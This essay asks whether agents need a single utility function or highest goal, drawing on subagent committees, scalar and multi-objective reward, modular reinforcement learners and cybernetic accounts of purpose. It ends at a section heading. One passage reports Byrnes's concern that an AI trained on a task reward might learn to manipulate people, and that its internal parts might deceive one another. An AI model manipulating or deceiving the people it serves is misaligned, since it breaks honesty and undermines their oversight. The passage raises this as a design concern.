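John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* begins with someone who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No utility function over toppings describes him, yet nobody can exploit him through a series of trades. Wentworth explains this behaviour by modelling him as a committee whose members must all agree to any change.

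Ana and Ben are a committee of two who share a flat and move only if neither would be worse off. Flat A is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, flat B is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and flat C is worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben.

| Move | Change for Ana | Change for Ben | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to A | +1 | +1 | Accept |
| C to B | −1 | +3 | Refuse |
| A to B | −2 | +2 | Refuse |
| B to A | +2 | −2 | Refuse |
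| A to C | −1 | −1 | Refuse |
| B to C | +1 | −3 | Refuse |

Suppose a single utility function *u* over the three flats produced these decisions. If the pair moves exactly when the new flat has higher utility, accepting the move from C to A implies *u*(A) > *u*(C). Refusing both moves between A and B implies *u*(A) = *u*(B), and refusing to go from C to B implies *u*(B) ≤ *u*(C). Together, these give *u*(A) = *u*(B) ≤ *u*(C) < *u*(A), which is impossible. If the pair also moves when the utilities are equal, refusing to go from A to B requires *u*(B) < *u*(A) and refusing to go back requires *u*(A) < *u*(B), which is also impossible.

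Ana and Ben are also not indifferent between A and B. If they were, they would move from flat A to flat B once the landlord improved B by half a point for each of them. But they would stay in A, because Ana would still lose a point and a half by moving.

A utility function over histories handles the case easily. It only has to include where the pair started.

| | Ends in A | Ends in B | Ends in C |
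|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Starts in C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every decision in the list of moves maximises these numbers. But living in flat B is worth 1 to a pair who began there and 0 to a pair who began in A, even though the flat, rent and housemates are the same. The table summarises the decisions but doesn't identify anything Ana and Ben jointly want.

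The same flats show how a money pump against incomplete preferences is supposed to work. Suppose another pair are willing to move whenever they disagree. They could start in A, move to B and then to C, which is worse than A for both of them. Ana and Ben avoid this by staying put when they disagree. The other pair can also avoid it by remembering that they gave up A and refusing anything worse. *There are no coherence theorems* claims more generally that the theorems people cite do not show that agents without a utility function must pursue a strategy that is worse than some alternative.

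A rule about remembered options protects the relaxed pair from the money pump in this example, though the money pump was supposed to show that only completeness would. Defenders of completeness call the rule a patch, with some justification. After leaving A, the pair will turn down C when they are in B, just as if they ranked B above C. The more options the pair give up, the more their choices look like those of an agent with a complete ranking.

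Wentworth claims that such a committee does not waste resources. For Ana and Ben, that depends on which moves are available. Suppose they live in C and can reach A only through B. Ana vetoes the move to B, so they stay in C, although both would be better off in A. She would agree to the first move if Ben could promise to make the second. Without a binding promise, he has a reason to stop at B, where he has 3 points, instead of going on to A, where he would have 1. A committee that votes on one move at a time can therefore miss gains that a planner with a single utility function would take. Members who can sign contracts have a reason to make the committee act more like one agent.

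*Why Subagents?* also shows that a large enough committee of utility maximisers can reproduce any agent's preferences over a finite set of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. The minimum number of members is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the three flats. The essay extends this to systems whose choices depend on how they reached their present state. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after visiting Washington, but Boston to New York after visiting Philadelphia. A theorist can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states, with no preference between them because the traveller can never swap one for the other. Wentworth's main real-world example is markets. Two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios because wealth is distributed differently among their traders, and in general no single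 utility function describes a market.

He suggests that human behaviour is often closer to a negotiation between several maximisers than to the work of one. That may be right, but the committee theorem is poor evidence for it, for the same reason that the rock's utility function is poor evidence of a goal. A program with the six decisions about flats typed into it would have no members and no payoffs, but the theorem would still represent it as a committee of two.

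### Whether one number is enough

Reinforcement learning makes the question practical, because a designer has to express the goal as a reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Silver, Sutton and colleagues rely on the same kind of signal in *Reward is enough*. They argue that one number per step can represent a weighted mix of objectives, trade-offs between now and later, and caution or boldness about risk. They regard methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions for special cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), where "scalar" means a single number.

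No weighted total of Ana's and Ben's points gives the decisions that they make together. Suppose a program chooses flats for them by maximising such a total, with weight *w* on Ana's points and 1 − *w* on Ben's. Flat A scores 1 + 2*w*, flat B scores 3 − 2*w* and flat C scores 2*w*. Ana and Ben would stay in A if they lived there, and likewise in B, so the program must score A and B equally, which requires *w* = ½. But then B scores 2 and C scores 1, so the program moves them from C to B, a move that Ana vetoes.

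A defender of scalar reward can appeal to the table that records where the pair started, so the dispute is about what a reward may depend on. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the usual kind, a Markov reward, which depends on the present situation and action but not on earlier history. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough". Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of Bob's possible paths. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

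One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only policies that use a different action in each state. A household version makes the difficulty easy to see. A robot alternates between two rooms and either mops or vacuums in each. Its owner wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, and doesn't mind which. Let *m*₁ and *v*₁ be the total reward, over the robot's lifetime, for mopping or vacuuming room one, and let *m*₂ and *v*₂ be the same for room two. Then

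(*m*₁ + *v*₂) + (*v*₁ + *m*₂) = (*m*₁ + *m*₂) + (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

The left-hand side adds the values of the two acceptable policies, and the right-hand side adds the values of the two unacceptable ones, mopping both rooms and vacuuming both rooms. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the left-hand side would be larger. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way.

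Such tasks also turn up when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion with one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both, so there may be no single goal that stays the same across situations. For a given finite environment and task, an efficient algorithm can decide whether a suitable reward function exists and construct one if it does.

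A better memory solves the mopping problem. If the robot's sensors also registered what it did in the previous room, the designer could reward vacuuming after mopping differently from vacuuming after vacuuming. Silver and colleagues place the reward signal in the environment, so the memory could also belong to a person who inspects both rooms before giving a score. The result of Abel and colleagues therefore does not refute "Reward is enough", but it does mean that someone or something has to keep the relevant record. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards which depend on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length.

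Bowling and colleagues set out the exact conditions under which preferences can be expressed as a scalar reward. They begin with preferences over histories, partly because they think that defining a goal as a set of policies leaves too small a role for intelligence, since the agent would only have to carry out a policy it was given. When the preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a reward function follows immediately. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the total change in utility. But calculating them may require the entire history, which a machine with limited memory cannot store.

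For a Markov reward they add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It holds when the utility of a history that begins with a step *t* and continues as *h* is

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) *u*(*h*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and *γ*(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. If two continuations, *A* and *B*, follow the same first step, the reward for that step cancels, leaving *u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = *γ*(*t*)(*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)). Because *γ*(*t*) cannot be negative, the first step may weaken or erase a preference about what comes next but cannot reverse it. The owner of the mopping robot wants vacuuming in room two after mopping in room one, but mopping after vacuuming, so her preference does reverse. The condition therefore fails unless the robot's observations in room two include what it did in room one.

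The analysis also covers cases in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate machine receives the reward. In these cases, the proof concerns what the designer can express, not what the machine will come to prefer.

Later work has concentrated on goals that reward cannot express even with more memory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that treat two outcomes as incomparable and goals whose parts have no common measure. People may have such goals. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy, which some people consider impossible to compare.

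Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, finds that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some Markov reward with several components picks out that set. In the mopping example, the robot can get one score for rooms mopped and another for rooms vacuumed, and a policy is acceptable if it scores at least one on each per round. Mopping both rooms scores (2, 0) and vacuuming both scores (0, 2), so both fail, while each mixed policy scores (1, 1) and passes. This reward uses two numbers where Silver and colleagues would use one, and the robot doesn't need to remember the previous room.

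If a single number can depend on enough of the past, it can express far more goals than the mopping example suggests, though not a goal that leaves some outcomes unranked. Vamplew and colleagues are right not to treat every case of several objectives as a weighted sum that no one has worked out yet.

### Several top-level goals

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, reject the single highest goal for a different reason. They ask why a dog seems to have a mind of its own while a chess computer, which can beat almost anyone, does not. They assume that both obey deterministic laws, so unpredictability can't explain the difference. They suggest that the chess computer lacks the right kinds of goals. It aims to win, and it creates and drops subgoals along the way, but it can't decide to do something else. In their view, an autonomous system needs several top-level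 goals that are not subgoals of one another, and it must be able to choose which to pursue. The goals need not be new or created by the system itself. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes her own choice even if both options already existed.

Covrigaru and Lindsay add that some of the goals must be homeostatic. If a mother asks her son to do the dishes in the sink, his goal ends when the dishes are clean. If a butler tells a new maid to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the cupboard, her goal becomes active again every time someone uses a plate. Newell's formal definition covers only the son's case. It describes a goal as a current state together with a set of final states that excludes it, so a system that reaches a final state no longer has the goal, whereas the maid still has hers when the cupboard is full. Covrigaru and Lindsay see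 homeostatic goals as an administrative level that keeps a system going while it chooses among tasks that it can finish.

A robot with several top-level goals still has to choose between them. If its battery is low, the floor is dirty and it goes to its dock, it seems to have ranked charging above cleaning. A defender of the single highest goal could argue that this ranking is the robot's real goal, and that charging and cleaning are just items in it.

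A ranking of goals settles which one comes first when an agent cannot pursue them all, but it is not a further goal that they serve. A robot that always puts charging before cleaning would still dock to charge if its brush broke, and would still clean if it never needed charging, so it does not do either one for the sake of the other.

A system can also choose without a ranking. Suppose a cleaning robot has one alarm for a low battery and another for a dirty floor, and whichever sounds first controls the wheels until its job is done. With the same charge and the same amount of dirt, the robot may charge on one evening and clean on another, depending on which alarm came first. No ranking of charge levels and floor conditions fits both choices, although some utility function over histories does, as one always does.

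The objection is stronger when the choices are systematic. Suppose the robot leaves a slightly dirty floor to recharge at 20 per cent but stays on a filthy one until 10 per cent, and an observer can predict its other choices from a few such switching points. Then a single utility function over charge and dirt is useful for prediction, and the robot trades charge against cleanliness at a definite rate. It still has no highest goal in the strict sense, because neither goal serves the other. And if the robot will never risk a flat battery, however dirty the floor, its preferences break the continuity condition and no single utility function can represent them.

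Covrigaru and Lindsay's definitions create a different problem. They treat two goals as the same if their final states are identical. "A charged battery and a clean floor" is then one goal, whose final states are those in which both conditions hold, so the same robot has one top-level goal or two depending on who writes the description. They accept something close to this, since they hold that autonomy is a property of a description of a system and depends on the observer. Their argument explains why people see a dog as more autonomous than a chess computer, but to find out how many goals a robot has, someone would have to break its brush, or keep its battery permanently full, and see what it goes on doing.

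## Systems made of several interacting parts

Breaking a robot's brush can show that charging does not serve cleaning, but it doesn't explain how a robot without a highest goal behaves sensibly when its parts could conflict. Engineers and psychologists have described several mechanisms that produce orderly behaviour even though no part represents what the whole system achieves.

### Layers and interrupts

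The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots out of simple controllers that all run at once. Pattie Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* describes a surveillance robot built this way to go from office to office. It has one module for following walls, one for going through doors and one for avoiding obstacles. Each module has its own connection to the sensors and can send commands to the wheels. When commands conflict, the obstacle module overrides the door module, which overrides the wall module.

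| What happens | Modules that send commands | Module that controls the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves along a wall | Walls | Walls |
| A door comes into view | Walls, doors | Doors |
| Someone steps into the doorway | Walls, doors, obstacles | Obstacles |
| The person moves away | Walls, doors | Doors |

At the end, the robot heads for the door only because the door is still in view. It has no plan, though it seems to return to one that the person had interrupted. If avoiding the person had turned the robot away from the door, it would have gone back to following the wall, and an onlooker might have thought it had changed its mind.

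A robot can follow a wall even if none of its modules contains an instruction to do so. Maes describes a robot, built by Mataric, in which one module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far from it and another steers away when it is too close. If the wall curves away, the distance grows and the first module turns the robot towards it. Without the second module, the robot would drive into the wall.

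Maes argues that behaviour of this kind is often more robust than centrally organised behaviour, because no component is more critical than any other and performance declines gradually when one fails. The wall follower doesn't illustrate this well, because it has only two modules and needs both. The surveillance robot would be more robust, because Maes suggests giving it spare obstacle-avoidance modules that use different sensors.

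In 1967, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, proposed a different mechanism for systems that work on one goal at a time, as people mostly do when they think. Such a system must be able to notice urgent needs while it is busy with something else, so Simon proposed an interrupt, a process that monitors for these needs and suspends the current activity when it detects one. He thought that emotion performs much of this function in people.

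A scene in Marvin Minsky's *Levels of Mental Activities* (2005) shows what an interrupt would do. Joan is crossing a street and thinking about what to say at a meeting. She hears a sound, turns her head, sees a car coming and sprints across. Minsky explains turning her head as an inborn reaction and her response to the car as partly learned. To choose between sprinting and going back, Joan has to deliberate by comparing the likely results of each. She can return to the meeting afterwards because she remembers what she was thinking about, whereas the surveillance robot has nothing to return to. Her deliberation represents possible outcomes, but it was not what interrupted her thoughts about the meeting.

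### Drives that compete for every step

Minsky points out that a rule such as "if you see food, eat it" would make an animal eat all the food it saw. The rule also needs a condition about the animal's own state, such as hunger. This condition comes from a drive, an internal quantity that grows while a need goes unmet and shrinks when the animal meets it.

A toy simulation published online by a programmer shows how much a few drives can do. An agent moves on a flat plane containing three green circles and a red one. It cannot learn and has no model of its world. It has one drive towards each green circle and a weaker one away from the red circle. At every step, the program generates ten random moves of equal length, and each drive assigns a value to each move. The agent makes the move with the highest value from any single drive, a method called winner-take-all. When the agent gets close enough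 to a green circle, the drive towards that circle fades and then gradually recovers.

Suppose the agent has just left circle A. These are invented values for three of its ten possible moves, leaving out the red circle:

| Move | Drive towards A | Drive towards B | Drive towards C | Highest value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| East | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| North-east | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

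The agent goes east. That brings it closer to C, so the drive towards C will probably determine the next step too, and the agent carries on until it arrives. The drive towards C then fades and the drive towards B takes over. By the time the agent reaches B, the drive towards A has recovered. In the published run, the agent kept travelling around the triangle, sometimes in a circuit and sometimes doubling back.

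The program contains no route and no aim of keeping all three places visited, but someone who saw only this path would probably say that the agent was patrolling. The observer's explanations would be even less accurate when the settings changed. When the programmer strengthened the drive away from the red circle, the agent stopped reaching the top green circle, because the way there passed too close to the red one. The agent still had a drive towards the top circle, but it was outweighed, which from outside looks like indifference. In another run, the programmer attached a mildly attractive object to the agent, so that the object was always nearby and never satisfied the agent for long. The agent zigzagged and went back to circles it had just visited. An observer who thought the agent was patrolling might conclude that it had forgotten its route.

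The agent's behaviour depends as much on the rule for settling conflicts as on the drives. When the programmer added the values together instead of picking the highest, the agent went to one spot and stayed there. The table shows how this can start. The drives towards B and C each give another move a higher value than north-east, but north-east has the highest total, so an agent that adds the values heads for the space between the two circles.

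The simulation shows that a system can regularly tour three places without any part that represents the tour. The programmer did not claim that it proved anything about people.

### A desire without a reward

Each drive in the simulation has a fixed target. Sloman's idea of architecture-based motivation explains how a system, such as a robot that plays with coloured blocks, could acquire new desires without any reward.

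A robot's camera registers a red block on top of a blue one, and the robot stores the description "red on blue" as a belief. From time to time, a mechanism copies a description from the store of beliefs into a separate store of desires. This time it copies "red on blue". Someone then knocks the blocks over. The belief changes to "red beside blue", but the copy stays the same. A selector picks "red on blue" from the store of desires. A planner compares it with the robot's current beliefs, finds that they differ, and works out that the gripper must lift the red block and put it on the blue one. The robot does this, its camera registers "red on blue" again, and the robot deletes the desire.

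The same description is a belief in one of the robot's stores and a desire in the other, because the robot changes its beliefs to match the blocks and moves the blocks to match its desires. No part of the loop calculates or predicts a reward.

"Red on blue" is an internal goal because it describes a state of affairs and steers the robot towards it. But it doesn't serve any other goal. The robot is stacking blocks because a mechanism copied the description, which is a cause and not a further purpose. The designer may have included the mechanism because robots that have it learn a lot about blocks, but this reason need not appear anywhere in the robot.

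Some utility function fits the behaviour of any system, including this robot, but no part of the robot uses one. The robot's design can't show whether human desires arise in this way.

### Four learners in one body

A reinforcement learning agent can have several learners, each with a different reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues at Princeton tested this design on an agent with four needs.

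The agent lived on a small grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It could see the nine squares around it and its four internal levels, which stood for things like water and food. Each level started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. All the levels fell by 0.004 at every step, so the agent could not stay in one corner permanently. It had a single run of 30,000 steps to learn.

One version of the agent used a single neural network. Its reward was the reduction in its total need, *D*, which combined the four levels *h*₁ to *h*₄:

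*D* = √((5 − *h*₁)⁴ + (5 − *h*₂)⁴ + (5 − *h*₃)⁴ + (5 − *h*₄)⁴)

At the start, every level is 4.5 below its set point, so *D* = 40.5. If the agent drinks until its water level reaches 1.5 and nothing else changes, *D* falls to 37.15 and the agent receives a reward of 3.35. If its other three levels had been at their set point of 5, the same drink would have reduced *D* from 20.25 to 12.25, for a reward of 8. So for the single network, the reward for drinking depends on how hungry the agent is.

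The modular version had four smaller networks, one for each need. Each network received the same information, including all four levels, but was rewarded only for its own. The drink is worth 8 to the water network in both cases and nothing to the others. Each network scored the four possible moves, and the agent added up the scores and usually chose the move with the highest total. The two versions had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. The researchers used the discount for future rewards that worked best for the single network, which should have favoured that version.

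Reinforcement learners usually need a period of random moves to find out what is available. The single network did better when this period was longer, in tests of up to 10,000 steps. With almost no random moves, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the networks help one another explore, because when the water network determines where the agent goes, the food network learns about places it would not have chosen.

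Halfway through, at step 15,000, the researchers also fixed one of the levels at 20, higher than any the agent had experienced. The modular agents kept their other three levels steady, but the single networks did not and showed no clear recovery. Each result is an average over 50 agents.

This second comparison may be less informative than it looks. A level of 20 is 15 above its set point, so if the single network's reward still included that level, as the published formula implies, *D* could never fall below 225. Raising another level from 4 to 5, with the remaining two at 5, would then earn about 0.002, instead of the 1 it would earn if all the other levels were at their set points. The modular agent's rewards would not shrink. The single network may therefore have failed because of how the formula combined the four needs. Adding up the squared distances of the four levels from their set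 points would avoid this problem and still give a single reward.

The group's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), compared the two designs in a wider variety of environments. It again found that modular agents explored without being made to and coped better with change. They also continued to do well as the number of needs increased, which the study attributes partly to more efficient representation.

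Related experiments support only a limited version of this result. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* found that an agent with specialised modules navigated better than less specialised ones, but its modules differed in function, not in needs. *CURIOUS* (2018) had earlier found that one shared network outperformed separate experts at moving a robot arm towards various goals. The shared network could probably apply what it learned from one type of goal to another, although such networks are more prone to forgetting. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) returned to a single learner for a problem with two resources. For language models, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a preprint in which single agents matched or beat several teams of agents with the same reasoning budget.

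None of these repeated the Princeton comparison. A single network can also learn to meet several needs, since the one at Princeton reached its set points before the researchers disturbed it. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to meet four needs with no part that is rewarded for meeting all of them, but weaker evidence that this is the best way to build such an agent.

### Different signals for different parts of a brain

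Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that animal brains are also divided in this way, because a reward that trains one part correctly may train another incorrectly. His main example is a young bird learning to sing.

Suppose each attempt at the song gets a score *s* from 0 to 10. The part of the brain that controls the bird's voice should receive a signal that rises with *s*. But another part controls how much time the bird spends practising instead of looking for food, and practice is most useful when the song is bad. That part needs a signal that makes practice more rewarding when *s* is low, such as 10 − *s*. Sending both parts the sum of the two signals would be useless, because *s* + (10 − *s*) is 10 however well the bird sings. Byrnes cites research on songbirds as evidence that the two parts receive different signals.

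Perception gives another reason for separate signals. A camper wakes to find a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain then changed to make such unpleasant experiences less likely, it might stop recognising spiders. The parts that identify spiders therefore have to learn from something else, such as errors in their predictions about what he will see next. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites more recent evidence against a uniform signal, including a finding that individual dopamine neurons encode prediction errors about different features.

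Byrnes argues against Silver and colleagues' claim that reward is enough. He notes that the claim is trivial if it refers to evolution, since selection for reproductive success has produced animals that can perceive and communicate. The claim is more interesting if it refers to what an animal learns in its lifetime, but he thinks that version is mostly false.

Defenders of Silver and colleagues can reply that a single reward would work if it were tied to outcomes far enough in the future. A bird rewarded only for raising chicks, with unlimited time to learn, might discover that practising improves its songs and that better songs lead to chicks. Byrnes accepts that for any motivation, some reward could in principle produce it, but he doubts that people could always calculate that reward. His examples show that convenient rewards can conflict, which matters a great deal to someone designing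 a brain, but they don't prove that no single reward would work.

Byrnes thinks that AI designers may also want separate training signals for different parts of an AI. If an AI is rewarded for inventing a better solar panel, and the same reward shapes what it tells people, it may learn to manipulate them to get on with the work. Byrnes would train the part that chooses its words on a signal for clear and honest communication. He has no detailed plan for this, and he warns that parts with different goals might try to deceive one another.

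### Whether the arbitrator is the real agent

A robot with one set of wheels can move in only one direction at a time, so something has to settle conflicts between its parts. People who think an agent has a single highest goal can argue that the part that settles these conflicts is the real agent. On this view, the other parts only provide input, and the rule for choosing between them is the highest goal.

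A rule can settle conflicts between commands without representing an end, because it only has to turn several commands into one. A system that represents an end must specify an outcome and favour actions according to whether they are likely to bring it about. Brooks's priority scheme does not do this. It has no standard for rejecting a module's commands, so if an engineer replaced the module that avoids obstacles with one that drives at them, the scheme would give the new commands the same priority as the old ones, and the robot would crash.

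The agent in the simulation always makes the move with the highest value, which makes its rule look more like a goal, but it does nothing to keep values high. If high values were its goal, its best strategy would be to stay just outside a green circle, where the drive towards the circle remains strong. Instead, it goes in, which makes the drive fade.

The modular agent at Princeton may not aim at total reward, even though it adds up predictions of future reward, because the sum of separate predictions can be wrong. In standard Q-learning, the method behind its four networks, each learner scores a move as if that learner would also choose every later move. Suppose an agent can turn left for food, turn right for water, or go straight on to a junction where it must choose one or the other. Food and water are each worth 10 if the agent gets them now and 9 if it waits.

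| Move | Food learner's score | Water learner's score | Sum | What the agent really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight on | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The agent goes straight on because each learner's score is calculated as if the agent will take that learner's preferred direction at the junction. A planner that maximized the total would turn left or right immediately.

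An arbitrator's rule may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a household robot chooses where to go by majority vote among three drives. The charging drive ranks the dock first, then the kitchen, then the hall. The cleaning drive ranks the kitchen first, then the hall, then the dock. The safety drive ranks the hall first, then the dock, then the kitchen. Two drives put the dock above the kitchen, two put the kitchen above the hall, and two put the hall above the dock. The vote settles every choice between two places, but no place is best overall because each loses to one of the others.

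*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) describes a general result of this kind, Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one. If such a rule never produces a cycle, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options without regard to the others, then a single voter decides everything. The theorem limits what an arbitrator can do with rankings alone. It does not apply to the simulation or the Princeton agent, which use numbers for the strength of each preference.

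Some systems have no single arbitrator that could be identified as the real agent. Maes describes Malone's Enterprise system, which shares processing jobs among a network of computers. A computer with a new job asks the others to estimate how long they would take to run it, and the job goes to the one with the lowest estimate. The purpose of the system is to keep the average running time low, but there is no central scheduler, and each computer only compares bids for its own jobs.

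The objection does succeed when the arbitrator predicts the results of different actions and compares them by a standard of its own. In Minsky's account of deliberation, for example, Joan chooses between crossing and retreating by considering where each might lead. A household robot could do the same if a central planner estimated how each module's command would affect the battery and the floor, then chose the best combination of charge and cleanliness. The modules would then be the planner's tools, and achieving that combination would be a reasonable description of the robot's highest goal.

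*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* makes the related concession that a fixed formula can merge several drives into one reward. The formula for *D* does this for the single network at Princeton.

An arbitrator can also have a highest goal that no such reward expresses. Suppose the planner picks the plan whose lower score is highest, so that neither need does badly. One plan scores 10 for charge and 0 for cleanliness, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. The planner picks the third, but no weighted total ranks that plan first. If charge has weight *w* and cleanliness has weight 1 − *w*, the plans are worth 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4, and at least one of the first two is always worth 5 or more. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states more generally that a Markov reward can reproduce a way of ranking policies on several objectives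 only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of their expected totals.

Engineers can often tell which kind of arbitrator a robot has by disabling the module that normally does a job. If the vacuum fails and the robot fetches a broom it has never used for cleaning, something in it probably represents a clean floor. If the remaining modules take turns controlling the wheels as before, the arbitrator was probably only settling conflicts. But the robot might ignore the broom because it can't use one, so engineers should first check that it can sweep on command.

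## Goals a system holds and outcomes assigned to it

If a robot picks up a broom when its vacuum fails, something inside it probably specifies a clean floor as the goal. Its manufacturer also wanted clean floors, and would have wanted them even if the robot had ignored the broom. People use "purpose" for both the manufacturer's goal and the robot's, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Four bearers of a purpose

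A purpose can belong to a system's designer, to the process that selected the system, to someone who observes it, or to the system itself. Suppose a firm lends customers a hundred vacuuming robots, each with slightly different settings, and then keeps making only the ten versions that customers complain about least.

| Bearer | What the purpose consists of | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An intention | Clean floors |
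| Selection process | A criterion that decides which variants survive | Few complaints |
| Observer | An interpretation of the behaviour | Guarding the house, according to a neighbour who sees a robot circling at night |
| System itself | An internal state that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it | A battery charge above 20 per cent |

A quiet robot that cleans badly may draw fewer complaints than a noisy one that cleans well, and the neighbour is mistaken. The selection process has a purpose only in a loose sense, because it has no intentions. When biologists say that porcupines have quills to deter predators, they mean roughly that porcupines with better quills left more descendants.

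An attributed outcome is a result that a designer, a selection process or an observer picks out from everything a system's behaviour brings about. An internal goal is a state inside the system that specifies something to bring about or maintain and steers the system's behaviour accordingly. The same outcome can be both, as when a homeowner wants the room at 20 °C and the thermostat is set to 20 °C. But an outcome is not the system's own goal just because it occurs regularly or because someone wanted it. A letter from the designer could establish what she intended, but to find out what the system's goals are, someone has to examine the system, or change something and see what it does.

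### Purpose as an observer sees it

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, tried to define purpose from outside. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) studies objects by their inputs and outputs and leaves aside their internal organisation. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The behaviour must also be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it, which rules out a thrown stone.

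"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that not all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to move without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. The paper does, however, call the purpose of a target-seeking torpedo intrinsic.

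The torpedo works by negative feedback, using the remaining error to correct its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the same idea to explain a kind of failure. If a machine that chases a moving light overcorrects each time, it swings in wider and wider arcs and misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Some systems also predict. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows what it is reacting to.

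The definition makes purpose depend on how someone could interpret the behaviour, which fits awkwardly with these examples. The torpedo's purpose is supposed to be intrinsic, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to take a drink, they argue, selects the drink, and the muscles follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain triggers movements but not a purpose. An observer who saw nothing but two similar arm movements could not tell which was voluntary, so the physiological fact must concern what produced the movements, and Rosenblueth and colleagues leave that out of their method.

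The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, he argued, then a perfectly still object is behaving whenever things move around it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* also defines a goal in terms of the object's "correlation" with something else, but doesn't explain the term. Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation, which would let almost any end state count as a goal. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly assuming human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also makes a loud noise and destroys itself, and people may say that its goal was the ship only because they know what navies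 want.

Feedback partly distinguishes the goals a system holds from the outcomes people assign to it. If a target ship changes course, a homing torpedo turns to follow it, but it makes no adjustment to keep the explosion loud. This difference is in the torpedo's own behavior, regardless of what the navy wants.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he emphatically objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They also asked, in a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a mechanism is steering a car that is following a man along a road to run him down.

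Whether a human driver or a mechanism is steering the car may make no difference to the man on the road until he ducks into a shop. A human driver might then wait outside or drive round to his house, while a mechanism that steers towards the nearest pedestrian would go after someone else. A bystander who wanted to stop the car would plead with a human driver, but would throw a coat over a mechanism's sensors. Taylor also pointed out that an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out his purpose. The man on the road, however, has to infer the driver's purpose.

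The philosopher Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with having one. He thought a torpedo serves the navy's purpose but has none of its own. A machine still exists when it is switched off, but an organism must stay active to exist, so its activity matters to it. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas held that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of experience as the subject has it, rather than on scientific explanation.

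The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is useful even to someone who rejects the claim that having a purpose requires experience. If experience is required, no test of a torpedo's steering could show that the torpedo has a purpose, and the argument becomes one about consciousness. If a suitable mechanism is enough, the torpedo can have the purpose of pointing at the ship while only serving the purpose of winning the war, because something in it specifies pointing at the ship and nothing in it specifies winning the war.

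### Why a marble in a bowl has no goal

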